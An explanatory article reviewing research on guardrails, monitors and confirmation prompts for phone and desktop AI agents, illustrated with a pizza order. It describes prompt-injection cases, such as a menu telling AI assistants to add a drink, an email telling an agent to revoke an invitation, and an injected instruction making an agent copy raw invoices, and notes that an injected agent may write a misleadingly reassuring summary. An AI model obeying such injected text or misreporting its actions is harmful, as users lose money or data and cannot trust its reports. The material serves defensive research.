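*SafePred* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents on desktop computers. Its world model predicts an action's short-term and long-term effects, compares them with written policies and sends the agent advice when it finds a violation. For a shopping agent, advice has an advantage over refusal because an agent told that the address is wrong can correct it.

### Choosing between the methods

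| | Review by a model | VeriSafe Agent | SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the action looks right | Whether the action satisfies rules made from the request | Whether the action looks dangerous |
| What the app's developer must do | Nothing | Declare states and wrap buttons | Nothing |
| What the agent's builder must do | Write a prompt or train a reviewer | Set up the translation and the "critical" flag | Run an 8-billion-parameter model |
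| When it calls a language model | At every step | At the start | At the start and at every step |
| False alarms | 60% on hard tasks (GPT-4o) | 2.7% at best | 40% on MobileRisk |
| Missed errors | 22% on web and desktop tasks (GPT-5) | 0.7% at best | 21% on MobileRisk |

The last two rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the results come from different tests and SeerGuard's figures measure unsafe behavior, not wrong orders. In practice, the choice will probably depend on whether the app's developer cooperates. VeriSafe suits a company that builds an agent for its own app, or a phone maker that can persuade app owners to cooperate, while everyone else needs a method that works from the screen.

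A builder can still use VeriSafe's main idea. Before the agent starts, a model translates the request into a handful of conditions. At checkout, an ordinary program reads the restaurant, dishes, quantities, address and total from the accessibility tree and tests them against the conditions. Lee, Im and colleagues decided against having a model define the states automatically, because a mistake in the definitions would undermine every check that relies on them. Reading five fields on one known page is a smaller job than defining those states, and the builder can test it in each app the agent will use.

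The program will sometimes find a field missing because the app has collapsed the list of dishes into a line that reads "2 items". VeriSafe's rule for undefined variables then blocks the order. The agent should first try to expand the list and read the names, since two marinaras would also appear as "2 items".

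## Deciding when to block an action

Suppose the agent is about to send the two pizzas to the office. A guardrail could block it when it opens the list of saved addresses, when it selects "Office", or when it taps "Place order". Opening the list is too early for a block, because an agent that is going to select "Home" opens the same list. The block has to come before the tap on "Place order" goes through, because that tap submits the order.

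A guardrail that blocks too early stops correct orders along with wrong ones, and users who are blocked often will probably switch it off. If it blocks too late, the money is already lost and the guardrail can only record what happened.

### The intervention window

Zhang and colleagues built their guardrail, MobileGrail, around an intervention window, which opens at the first action that no legitimate reading of the user's request can explain. The window closes at the commit step, the action that would produce the unauthorised effect. The guardrail may block at any point in the window and must block at the commit step.

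In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $30 to Daniel:

| Step | What the agent does | What the guardrail should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finds Daniel's number, ending in 0173, in WhatsApp | Allow |
| 6 | Selects a recipient with a different number | May block |
| 7 | Enters the amount | May block |
| 8 | Taps "Send", which opens a confirmation dialog | May block |
| 9 | Taps "Confirm", which moves the money | Must block |

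The guardrail can justify blocking the agent when it selects the wrong recipient at step 6, even though the selection moves no money and the agent could still correct it. By then, the agent has begun a specific unauthorised operation, the wrong recipient is identifiable, and the guardrail can tell the agent what to change. At step 5, the only evidence would have been that the agent was preparing a payment, which the user had asked for.

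The "Send" button at step 8 is harder to judge. In this app it only opens a dialog, but in another it might send the payment immediately. Buttons can also differ within a single app. In Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog, but "Share" shares the file as soon as the user has chosen a recipient. A guardrail that checks actions only at a confirmation page may therefore miss those that take effect without one.

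Zhang and colleagues call such steps commit-ambiguous. In their training and tests, "safe" remains the correct label for a "Send" that only opened a dialog, but a guardrail is not penalised for answering "unsafe". This exception applies only when the recipient and amount are already in place. A button labelled "Review" or "Next" doesn't qualify, since its label shows that another step follows. The exception also covers only unauthorised operations, so blocking a correct transfer at "Send" is still a false alarm.

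In the pizza order, the window opens when the agent selects "Office" and closes when it taps "Place order". If the app has kept the office address from the last order, the agent doesn't need to tap "Office", so the window opens when it goes to checkout with the wrong address still selected. An unwanted dessert in the same order would have its own window, starting when the agent adds it.

### OS-Sentinel and early labels

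A guardrail learns when to block an action from labelled examples. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MobileRisk, a collection of agent trajectories in which people marked the first unsafe step of each unsafe trajectory. Yu and colleagues later tested SeerGuard on this collection. Zhang and colleagues examined three of the MobileRisk labels and found that all three were on steps that did no harm. In one trajectory, a user asks an agent to clear the cache. The label is on step 7, where the agent taps "Show all items", but the agent doesn't confirm the removal until step 28. In another, the label is on a one-second wait after the agent opens an app.

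These labels are reasonable marks of where a risk begins, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But a guardrail trained on them learns to block agents for opening an app. The MobileRisk score adds to the problem by penalising early and late alarms equally.

Sun and colleagues tested a guardrail, also called OS-Sentinel, on the collection. It has two parts. A rule-based verifier checks for changes to system files, sensitive words such as financial terms, and patterns such as credit card numbers. A vision-language model evaluates the screen and the proposed action in context. In the standard "strict" mode, OS-Sentinel flags a step if either part does.

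Strict mode catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. If each part missed 10% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless steps, independently of the other, strict mode would miss only 1% of violations but wrongly flag 19% of harmless steps. Requiring both parts to agree would miss 19% and wrongly flag 1%. The word list is a particular worry for a shopping agent because financial terms also appear on the checkout page of a correct order.

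### MobileGrail's record of what the user authorised

MobileGrail runs on the phone itself, so screenshots of payments and messages don't have to go to a remote server. The model has only about 2 billion parameters and receives the current screen plus at most three earlier ones. By step 6 of the transfer to Daniel, it no longer receives the WhatsApp screen from step 2. Without that screen, the guardrail can't tell the right recipient from the wrong one.

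MobileGrail therefore carries a short written record from step to step. For the pizza order, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Authorised | Two plain margheritas from restaurant R, delivered to "Home", for at most $40 |
| Unauthorised | The menu tells AI assistants to add a large drink |
| Completed | Nothing yet |

Details that the user left for the agent to find, such as Daniel's number, go into the authorised part along with their source. Instructions from the screen go into the unauthorised part. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know whether an invitation in the workspace app Notion matches the details in an email. The email also tells the agent to revoke the invitation. MobileGrail records the details as authorised and the revocation as unauthorised, so it can still recognise an attempt to revoke the invitation after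 the email has left the screen.

The list of completed operations is meant to catch repetitions. If the user asked for one order and the list already contains it, a second tap on "Place order" exceeds the request. This check can fail when the screen is slow to update after the first tap. MobileGrail adds an operation only once there is evidence that it took effect, so the list may still be empty when the agent taps again.

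At each step, MobileGrail labels the action "safe" or "unsafe" according to whether the action itself would cause a violation, and separately decides whether to "allow" or "block" it. It always blocks unsafe actions, but it can also block safe ones. For example, selecting the wrong recipient is safe because no money moves, but MobileGrail may still block it. With only one label, a developer who wanted earlier blocks would have to mark selecting a recipient as unsafe, and the guardrail would learn to label that step unsafe in legitimate transfers too.

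### Training on apps that record each action's effect

Because outsiders can't see what a tap does inside a real bank's systems, Zhang and colleagues assembled 32 apps in which they could see the effects. Of these, 22 imitate services such as banks, shops and ride-hailing, and ten are existing Android apps. After every action, the environment reports what changed. For example, the report shows the recipient and amount if tapping "Send" creates a transfer, but shows no transfer if the tap only opens a dialog.

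Several AI models generate the training examples. One invents an attack, such as a message meant to redirect a payment. Others set up and operate the apps. A checking model then compares each recorded change with the user's request. A run counts as unsafe only if an unauthorised effect occurred, and the action that caused it is labelled the commit step.

MobileGrail first learned to imitate explanations and decisions written by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 21,605 steps from 2,239 trajectories. Reinforcement learning then adjusted its timing. At a commit step, MobileGrail gained 2 points for blocking and lost 2 for allowing. Outside the window, it gained 1 point for allowing and lost 1 for blocking. Within the window but before the commit step, neither choice changed the score, so it could block early or wait. A separate reward of up to 1 point depended on the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

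The second stage halved the share of violations that MobileGrail blocked before the window opened, from 11.0% to 5.2%. It did not make MobileGrail better at stopping violations, since the share of commit steps it let through rose from 19.0% to 20.3%. The share it judged unsafe and blocked also rose, from 71.4% to 76.2%. Both shares could rise because MobileGrail less often blocked a commit step while calling it safe. Those blocks also protect the agent's user, who benefits from the block and not from the judgment.

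### The test on 210 unsafe trajectories

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, MobileVeto, with 210 unsafe trajectories. Each has a harmless counterpart in which the agent performs the same kind of operation legitimately, usually because the user asked for it. Some unsafe trajectories contain more than one violation, and there are 290 commit steps in all.

| Guardrail | Commit steps judged unsafe and blocked | Commit steps let through | Violations blocked before the window | Harmless tasks blocked at least once |
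|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MobileGrail's base model | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| OS-Sentinel, using Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 22.4% | 57.1% |

MobileGrail missed 59 of the 290 violations and interrupted 33 of the 210 harmless tasks. Gemini missed 10 violations and interrupted 16 harmless tasks. Training made MobileGrail, a very small model, far more useful, but a user who chooses it to keep screenshots on the phone accepts about six times as many missed violations as with Gemini.

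OS-Sentinel did much worse than Kimi, the model it runs on, but much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave Kimi a detailed safety policy, with rules for individual apps and worked examples, and did not give it to OS-Sentinel. OS-Sentinel's rule-based verifier can't have caused the gap in missed violations, because in strict mode it can only add alarms. This is useful for builders to know, since they can write a policy for each supported app without training anything.

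MobileGrail did about as well on unfamiliar apps as on familiar ones, intercepting 76.0% of violations in nine apps that were not used in its training and 76.7% in the others. But most of the 32 apps are imitations that the researchers built, and the violations came from staged attacks. None of the apps delivers food, and the benchmark isn't designed to measure how often MobileGrail would stop an agent from ordering three pizzas instead of two.

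The false alarms would be a burden in ordinary use. If 20 of 1,000 orders were wrong, MobileGrail's rates would give about 16 correct alarms and 154 false ones, and Gemini's about 19 correct and 74 false. The harmless tasks in MobileVeto are meant to resemble violations, so false-alarm rates might be lower for everyday errands, but it isn't clear that orders ending in a payment are easy to judge.

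### What the record contributes

Zhang and colleagues compared 35 pairs of steps to find out whether the record of authorisation matters. In each pair, the agent takes the same action, such as sending a document to two people, but only one of the two users has authorised it. A guardrail gets a pair right only if it blocks the unauthorised action and allows the authorised one, so a guardrail that blocked every sensitive action would score zero.

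A guardrail with the full record got 22 of the 35 pairs right. After training without the authorised and unauthorised parts, it got 7, which is no better than tossing a coin for each step (about 9). With a free-form summary in place of those parts, it got 18. The gap between 22 and 7 is strong evidence that the record lets the guardrail judge whether an action is authorised, rather than respond mainly to how dangerous it looks. These variants learned from a different teacher model and had no reinforcement learning, so the scores are not for the version of MobileGrail in the table.

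### A guarded agent on GhostEI-Bench

In a benchmark of recorded trajectories, blocking an action doesn't change what the agent does next. To see how an agent responds to blocks, Zhang and colleagues ran MobileGrail alongside a Qwen3.8-27B agent on the 110 tasks of GhostEI-Bench, Chen and colleagues' test of deceptive pop-ups and messages.

| Outcome | Without MobileGrail | With MobileGrail |
|---|---|---|
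| Task completed | 48 | 58 |
| Full attack success | 13 | 3 |
| Partial attack success | 12 | 18 |
| Benign failure | 37 | 31 |
| Vulnerability rate | 34.2% | 26.6% |

The guarded agent completed more tasks because a block doesn't end the run. MobileGrail tells the agent which limit it was about to cross, and the agent continues with the user's task. SeerGuard, which ends the task at the first alarm, made agents complete fewer harmless tasks.

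Partial successes became more common because the benchmark counts attacks that MobileGrail interrupts halfway as partial successes. Stopping a payment attack halfway saves the money, but an attack aimed at a password may already have done half of its damage by then. In total, 21 attacks succeeded at least partly, down from 25.

Choosing a better agent would have helped more. Without any guardrail, GPT-6-Luna was less vulnerable than the guarded Qwen agent and completed more tasks.

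### Five seconds per step

On a phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, the fastest version of MobileGrail took a median of 4.7 seconds per decision and used about 3.7 GiB of memory. One decision in ten took longer than 7.4 seconds. This version uses 4-bit weights and gives shorter explanations, and it intercepted 71.4% of violations, down from 76.2%. Gemini, called from the same phone, took 5.1 seconds, including network time.

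An order with 20 steps would take about a minute and a half longer. The delay also means more time passes between when the agent looks at the screen and when it taps, so an ordinary program still has to make the last comparison before the agent taps "Place order".

### CORA's risk budget

MobileGrail's strictness comes from its training, and its user can't adjust it. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail based on a limit the user chooses, such as "at most 1% harmful steps".

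CORA has two models. The first, called the Guardian, gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's request, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the second model, called the Diagnostician, looks for the cause and picks a response:

| Diagnosis | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
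| Misuse: the request itself is harmful | Abort | The user wants to pay with a stolen card |
| Injection: text on the screen redirects the agent | Confirm with the user | The menu supplies a new delivery address |
| Misbehavior: the agent has made a mistake | Reflect and try again | The agent has selected "Office" |

The paper's own cases follow this scheme only loosely. For example, when an agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, CORA asked the user to confirm, although the benchmark classes the case as misbehavior. The routing makes false alarms less disruptive, since asking the agent to reflect takes a few seconds, whereas aborting a food order leaves the user without dinner. Asking the user to confirm an injected address is riskier, because it protects them only if they notice the change.

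The Guardian has to score the action and not just the screen, since "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" may appear on the same screen. Both models treat the user's original request as fixed and any text on the screen only as evidence, a rule Feng and colleagues call Goal-Lock. With the threshold at 0.7, harmful executed steps made up 1.30% of all steps with Goal-Lock and 5.58% without it.

### From a budget to a threshold

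CORA derives the threshold from a calibration set of steps that people or programs have already labelled as harmful or harmless. It can't use the user's 1% as the threshold because a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm. The method is called conformal risk control, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved its guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022).

Let n be the number of calibration steps, α the budget, and H(τ) the number of harmful calibration steps with a risk score of τ or less. These are the harmful steps that a threshold of τ would let through. CORA chooses the largest τ for which

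(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration steps and a budget of 1%, the condition becomes (H + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so H can be at most 9. To find the threshold, the builder sorts the harmful steps by score. If the ninth-lowest score is 0.38 and the tenth is 0.42, the threshold must be below 0.42.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, still unknown step as a harmful one that is let through. The proof adds that step to the 999 others and uses the largest threshold that lets through at most 10 harmful steps among all 1,000. If the new step is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the harmful steps let through is at most 1%. CORA's threshold can't be more permissive than this one, because CORA has already counted the new step as harmful and let through, so its risk is also at most 1%.

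The argument holds even if the Guardian is inaccurate. If the scores were random, the threshold would fall until few harmful steps got through, and most harmless steps would also go to the Diagnostician. A more accurate Guardian needs fewer interruptions to stay within the budget.

If the calibration set has fewer than 99 steps, no threshold satisfies a 1% budget, because 1 / (n + 1) alone exceeds it, where n is the number of steps. A 0.1% budget requires at least 999 steps, and with exactly 999, a threshold satisfies it only if no harmful step in the set falls under that threshold.

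### CORA's results

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm. It has 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps, split equally among misuse, injection and misbehavior, and 150 harmless tasks. CORA used the phone agent AutoGLM. "GPT-5 mini" here refers to another agent running alone.

| System | Steps executed | Harmful executed steps, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 0.40% |
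| AutoGLM | 44.4% | 3.58% |
| AutoGLM with a model as reviewer | 46.5% | 4.30% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% |

These figures are for the harmful tasks. The paper calls the first column "goal achievement", but its appendix defines it as the share of steps that the agent executed, and an agent can execute many steps without achieving anything. With CORA, AutoGLM executed many more steps, and the share of harmful steps rose slightly. AutoGLM did less harm per executed step with CORA than without it, but the guardrail did not reduce the overall harm in these tasks.

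Some of the figures also conflict with the paper's definitions. The share of harmful steps among executed steps can't be lower than their share among all steps, yet the paper gives 0.34% and 0.40%, respectively, for GPT-5 mini. The paper also reports that adding a keyword filter raised AutoGLM's rate from 3.58% to 24.37%, even though the filter can only block actions. Differences of a percentage point or less in this table therefore mean little.

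CORA's strongest result is on the harmless tasks, where it sent only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician. If these interruptions were spread evenly, about one in twelve harmless 20-step orders would be interrupted. On MobileRisk, CORA flagged 55 of the 102 safe trajectories and missed 24 of the 102 unsafe ones. SeerGuard did better on both, flagging 41 safe trajectories and missing 21 unsafe ones. A builder can't tell from these two results how often CORA would interrupt real orders.

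Another test shows that a generous budget can let through harmful steps that a stricter threshold would block. On 1,075 held-out steps with a budget of 5%, the method chose a threshold of 0.952. Harmful executed steps came to 2.42% of the total, well within the budget, and the paper prefers this setting because it executed the most steps. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 0.56%. Moving from 0.5 to 0.952 let 45 more steps through, 20 of them harmful. Few people would accept that exchange for payments, even though it stays within the budget.

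CORA isn't ready to run on a phone. Its models are based on a 9-billion-parameter model, and Feng and colleagues ran them on a server with eight A100 graphics processors. The average step on that server took 21.4 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds for AutoGLM alone. Steps that CORA blocked took 34.1 seconds.

### What a 1% budget promises

Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions, on average. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it counts blocked steps as harmless and divides by all proposed steps. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 steps, CORA lets 800 run, and 10 of those are harmful. The budget is met, but 1.25% of the executed steps are harmful. If CORA let only 100 steps run and 10 were harmful, the budget would still be met, but 10% of the executed steps would be harmful.

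Users care about whole orders, and errors accumulate over the steps of an order. If 1% of steps are harmful, a 20-step order has an expected 0.2 harmful steps. If errors were independent, 18% of orders would contain at least one. Clustered errors would affect fewer orders, but each affected order would contain more harmful steps on average.

A 1% budget may not restrain the agent at all. Suppose 20 in 1,000 pizza orders are wrong, each order takes 20 steps, and only the tap on "Place order" counts as harmful. Then 20 of the 20,000 steps are harmful, or 0.1%. A calibration set of 999 such steps would contain about one harmful step, far fewer than the nine the formula allows. The threshold would therefore rise to 1, and CORA would let every action through, including all 20 wrong orders, while the guarantee still held.

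The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, states that the expectation covers both the calibration data and the new case. A builder, however, calibrates once and must use the resulting threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a medical example of how much this can matter, in which a program marks tumours in images and should miss no more than 10% of the tumour area. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the target, but many individual divisions must have exceeded it.

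The Diagnostician can also push harmful steps over the budget, because the formula covers only the steps that the Guardian lets through, not what the agent does after a reflection or a confirmation. In one test with the complete system, harmful executed steps reached 5.67%, above the 5% budget. The same threshold had given 2.42% in the other test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the share of executed steps was also higher, so the Diagnostician may have let some of the rejected actions through.

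Finally, the proof assumes that the calibration steps and the new step are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A checkout page redesigned after calibration breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who looks for actions with low risk scores. CORA itself can also break it, because blocking an action may lead the agent to screens that never occurred during calibration.

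### Remedies

Feng and colleagues offer two remedies for differences between calibration and use. One is to weight the calibration steps. If delivery apps supply 10% of the calibration steps but 40% of the steps in real use, each delivery step gets a weight of 4, so a harmful one uses four times as much of the budget as it would without weighting. Upper and lower limits on the weights keep a rare app from dominating the result. Weighting corrects for a different mix of apps, but not for a delivery app that has changed since the calibration. Feng and colleagues don't claim that it restores the full guarantee.

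Steps from the same task tend to resemble each other, so the other remedy keeps all the steps of a task, and all tasks made from the same template, in just one of the training, calibration or test sets. This prevents near-copies of test steps in the other sets from making the Guardian look better than it is. Steps from the same task are still not independent, however, so 999 steps from 50 orders are much weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

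A builder can avoid several of these problems by calibrating on whole orders. Each order then counts once, and it counts as harmful if the threshold would let through any harmful step in it. With 999 orders and a budget of 1%, at most 9 orders may count as harmful. If about 20 of the 999 are wrong, the threshold now has to stop at least 11 of them to stay within the budget. Labelling 999 orders takes far more effort than labelling 999 steps.

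The method can also limit the expected loss in money. Angelopoulos and colleagues' theorem covers any loss that has a known maximum and never increases when the threshold becomes stricter. If an order can cost at most $40 and the expected loss may not exceed 10 cents per order, the budget for 999 calibration orders and the next order is $100. Reserving $40 for the next order, whose loss is unknown, leaves $60 for losses that the threshold fails to prevent in the calibration orders. Each error counts by the money it loses, so ordering one pizza too many uses less of the $60 than sending an order to the wrong city.

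The condition about stricter thresholds matters if blocking can also do harm, such as by making a rent payment late. If the loss includes that harm, a stricter threshold can increase the loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. The budget should therefore cover only the harm from actions that run, and the builder should count blocked legitimate orders separately.

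## Asking the user to confirm or take over

When a guardrail blocks a tap on "Place order", or gives it a risk score above the threshold, the agent can ask the user what to do instead of giving up on the order. It may also need to ask earlier, such as when the app holds two addresses labelled "Home". Asking protects the user only if the agent asks at the right moments and the user notices any problem before answering.

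### Four kinds of request

Besides asking the user to confirm or take over, an agent can ask for a clarification or a choice. In a clarification, it asks for information it needs and can't find on the phone. In a choice, it presents the options it has found and the user picks one.

| Situation | Suitable request | In the pizza order |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Clarification | "Home" matches two saved addresses |
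| Substitution | Choice | The margherita has sold out |
| Price change | Confirmation of the new total | A higher delivery fee brings the total to $41 |
| Payment | Confirmation or takeover | The agent is ready to tap "Place order" |
| Password | Takeover | The app has signed the user out |

When an agent proposes a substitution, it should list the options instead of asking a yes-or-no question. A user can easily accept "Shall I order the buffalo mozzarella instead?" without learning that marinara is also available. The agent should also give the final total for each option. With $7 in fees, two marinara pizzas come to $33 and two buffalo mozzarella pizzas come to $45, which is over the limit.

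*Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses for choices like this, and two of its rules are useful for orders. If details of the options are missing, the agent gathers them before it pauses, so that the user can answer once. If the app has filled in a value by default, such as the $5 tip in the pizza order, the agent tells the user the value and what accepting it would mean.

The agent doesn't need to ask separately about a price rise while the total stays within $40, because the final confirmation will show the higher price. If the total passes $40, or rises after the user has approved it, the agent needs a new approval.

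Having the user take over at checkout, as Gemini does, keeps the agent from getting the last tap wrong. But the app's checkout page doesn't show the original request, so a user who has forgotten the $40 limit gets no reminder. An agent can first show how the payment compares with the request, then hand over the phone.

Passwords, card numbers and verification codes call for a takeover because the agent has no need to see them.

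### Manual mode in AppAgent v2

*AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone agent with an early form of user takeover. The agent examines the current screenshot and switches to manual mode if the next steps involve a password, a payment or another private matter. The user then operates the phone, and the agent keeps no information from this period. The agent resumes the task when the user types "finish".

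The agent decides when to hand control to the user, so if it mistakes a one-tap "Reorder" button for an ordinary link, it will place the order without asking. When the user signals "finish", the agent can't tell whether they paid, cancelled the order or had a card declined, so it has to read the screen again before it continues.

### Training an agent to ask

Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *InquireMobile*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to ask for help. They first collected 80,345 screenshots by having people wander through apps on real phones. Annotators kept 975 screens on which an agent should involve the user and sorted them into five categories:

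| Category | Why the agent should ask | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Intent confirmation | A pop-up or a vague request leaves the next action unclear | The user only mentions that some clothes have worn out |
| Privacy and security | The app requires a login or a permission | Open an app in which the user isn't signed in |
| Risk | The action pays, deletes or the like | Transfer money |
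| Combination | Several of these reasons apply | Book the cheapest plane ticket between two cities |
| Others | None of the above fits | Open an app that is hard to find on the phone |

The annotators wrote a task for each screen. GPT-4o drafted a reason for asking the user and a question to ask, and the annotators corrected its drafts. Besides ordinary actions such as click and swipe, the model could choose "call user", with the question as its argument.

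In the first stage of training, the model imitated these examples and 3,000 ordinary steps that needed no question. In the second, it produced four responses to each example and received rewards for correct formatting, the right type of action and the right argument. For a question, the argument reward depended on how closely the wording matched a reference. This is a weak signal for payments, since a question that names the wrong amount shares nearly all its words with the correct question.

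Ai and colleagues then tested the model on 190 instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, on an emulator and two real phones.

| Model | Asked correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| After the first stage only | 27.9% | 2.2% |
| After the second stage only | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| After both stages (InquireMobile) | 52.6% | 7.9% |
| GUI-R1-3B, the best baseline at asking | 5.8% | 4.8% |

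After the first stage alone, the model often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to carry on. The second stage reduced these needless questions, and the two stages together worked much better than either alone. Even so, InquireMobile completed only about 15 of the 190 tasks. It still tapped the wrong places, opened the wrong apps and misread pages. About 200 people rated the behavior of several models, and InquireMobile's average score was the highest, at only 2.25 out of 5.

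The gap between 52.6% and 5.8% somewhat overstates InquireMobile's advantage, because Ai and colleagues compared its rate of correct asking only with those of small models they had not trained to ask. They also tested larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reported only their task completion rates, the highest of which was 6.3%.

An agent that asks correctly about half the time is far too unreliable for payments. A builder can let the model decide when to ask for clarification, but ordinary code should require confirmation before every known commit step, whether or not the model asks for it.

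### Questions that agents fail to ask

*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that information is missing. Annotators wrote 45 clear tasks, removed a necessary detail from each and checked that it wasn't stored on the phone. For example, an agent has to email someone named Kevin, whose address is in neither the contacts nor the mail app. The agent can ask GPT-4.1, which plays the user and knows the missing detail.

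Paired with a separate grounding model, GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.4%. Gemini asked an average of 0.36 questions per task, so it asked in at most 16 of the 45 tasks, although all of them required a question. In a payment app, an agent that doesn't ask may guess the missing information.

In a later post, the MobileWorld team tested five models without the separate grounding model:

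| Model | Tasks that require a question | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.4% | 42.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.2% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 51.3% |

Gemini ranked second on ordinary tasks and last on tasks that required asking the user a question, and Qwen's rankings were the reverse. A good score for operating apps is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will ask when it should. Newer models may do better, but a builder has to test this separately.

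Kong and colleagues also score how well agents ask questions. A task solved after one question earns 1 point, and a task solved after two earns half a point. They divide the total by 45 plus the number of other tasks in which the agent asked anything, so needless questions lower the score. GPT-5 scored 0.40, Claude 0.25 and Gemini 0.19. The measure is sensible for clarifying questions, but it would penalise an agent that asked for confirmation before paying for a fully specified order. Training an agent to maximise the score may therefore teach it to skip this confirmation, which is the most important question to ask.

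Requests that depend on the user's habits are harder still. In *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent may receive an instruction such as "order lunch for me today", along with a log of the user's past phone activity. It can infer the user's tastes from the log or ask a simulated user. Even models that did well on clear instructions completed fewer than half of the vague ones. On these personalised tasks, 93.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors came from failing to clarify or from following only some of the user's preferences. The simulated user always answers, so the benchmark doesn't show what an agent does when the user doesn't reply.

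Builders who want to teach an agent to hand over control also need examples of sensitive screens. *GUI agent* (Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find them automatically. A language model starts from one demonstrated task and generates related ones, which a phone agent carries out on an emulator. Training rewards the model for tasks that are new and lead to sensitive screens. In three rounds, the model ran out of new tasks after about 160, 100 and 70 attempts. Nayak and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had covered most of the possible tasks, but the model may have failed to generate many that remained. They don't measure whether an agent trained on these screens hands over control correctly.

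### What a confirmation should show

An approval prompt can describe the next action correctly without revealing what is wrong with it. "Pay $37 to restaurant R?" looks harmless even if the agent switched the address to the office ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the file contains data the user did not agree to share.

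The recommended confirmation prompt repeats the user's instruction word for word and shows the exact action that will run. It also describes the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps, lets the user check the evidence for each claim, and shows where evidence is missing.

For a purchase, the user needs to see the payee, items, full amount with fees, delivery address, payment method and any difference from the request. A program should read these values from the app, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. If the agent has mistaken the buffalo mozzarella pizza for the plain margherita, its summary will list two margheritas, and the user will approve an order that isn't in the basket. An agent influenced by an injected instruction might also write a reassuring summary. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a recorder stores the agent's actions and never uses the agent's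 own account of them.

Suppose the agent has reached checkout and the app has added the $5 tip. The confirmation could look like this:

| On the confirmation | Source |
|---|---|
| **You asked:** "Order two margherita pizzas from restaurant R to my home, for at most $40." | The user's own words |
| **Different from your request:** the total is $2 over your limit, and the app has added a $5 tip | A program's comparison of the request with the checkout page |
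| **Pay to:** Restaurant R, Mill Lane branch | Checkout page |
| **Items:** 2 × Margherita, $30 | Basket, with the list of dishes expanded |
| **Delivery $4, service fee $3, tip $5. Total: $42** | Checkout page |
| **Deliver to:** Home, 18 Station Road | Checkout page |
| **Pay with:** Visa ending in 4821, selected by the app | Checkout page |
| **Cancelling:** free until the restaurant accepts the order | The app's terms |
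| **Buttons:** "Place order for $42", "Remove tip", "Don't order" | |

The differences come near the top because a user may not read to the end. The full street address appears beside "Home" because the label may belong to an old address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action, so the confirmation includes a line on cancelling. If the user taps "Remove tip", the agent should remove the tip, read the page again and show a new confirmation, because the change may affect other values.

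If the program can't find the address, the confirmation should read "Address: not found on the checkout page" and leave out the button that places the order. If the program finds no difference, it can list the fields it compared, but it shouldn't report that everything is correct, because it can't determine whether the Mill Lane branch is the one the user meant.

The agent should also correct obvious mistakes before it asks the user to confirm. If the request specifies "Home" and the checkout page shows the office address, the agent should change the address without asking. Otherwise, correcting a mistake that a program has already found depends on the user noticing it.

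### Whether people notice the mistake

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a prompt's content matters. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers of an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
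|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a log of all earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

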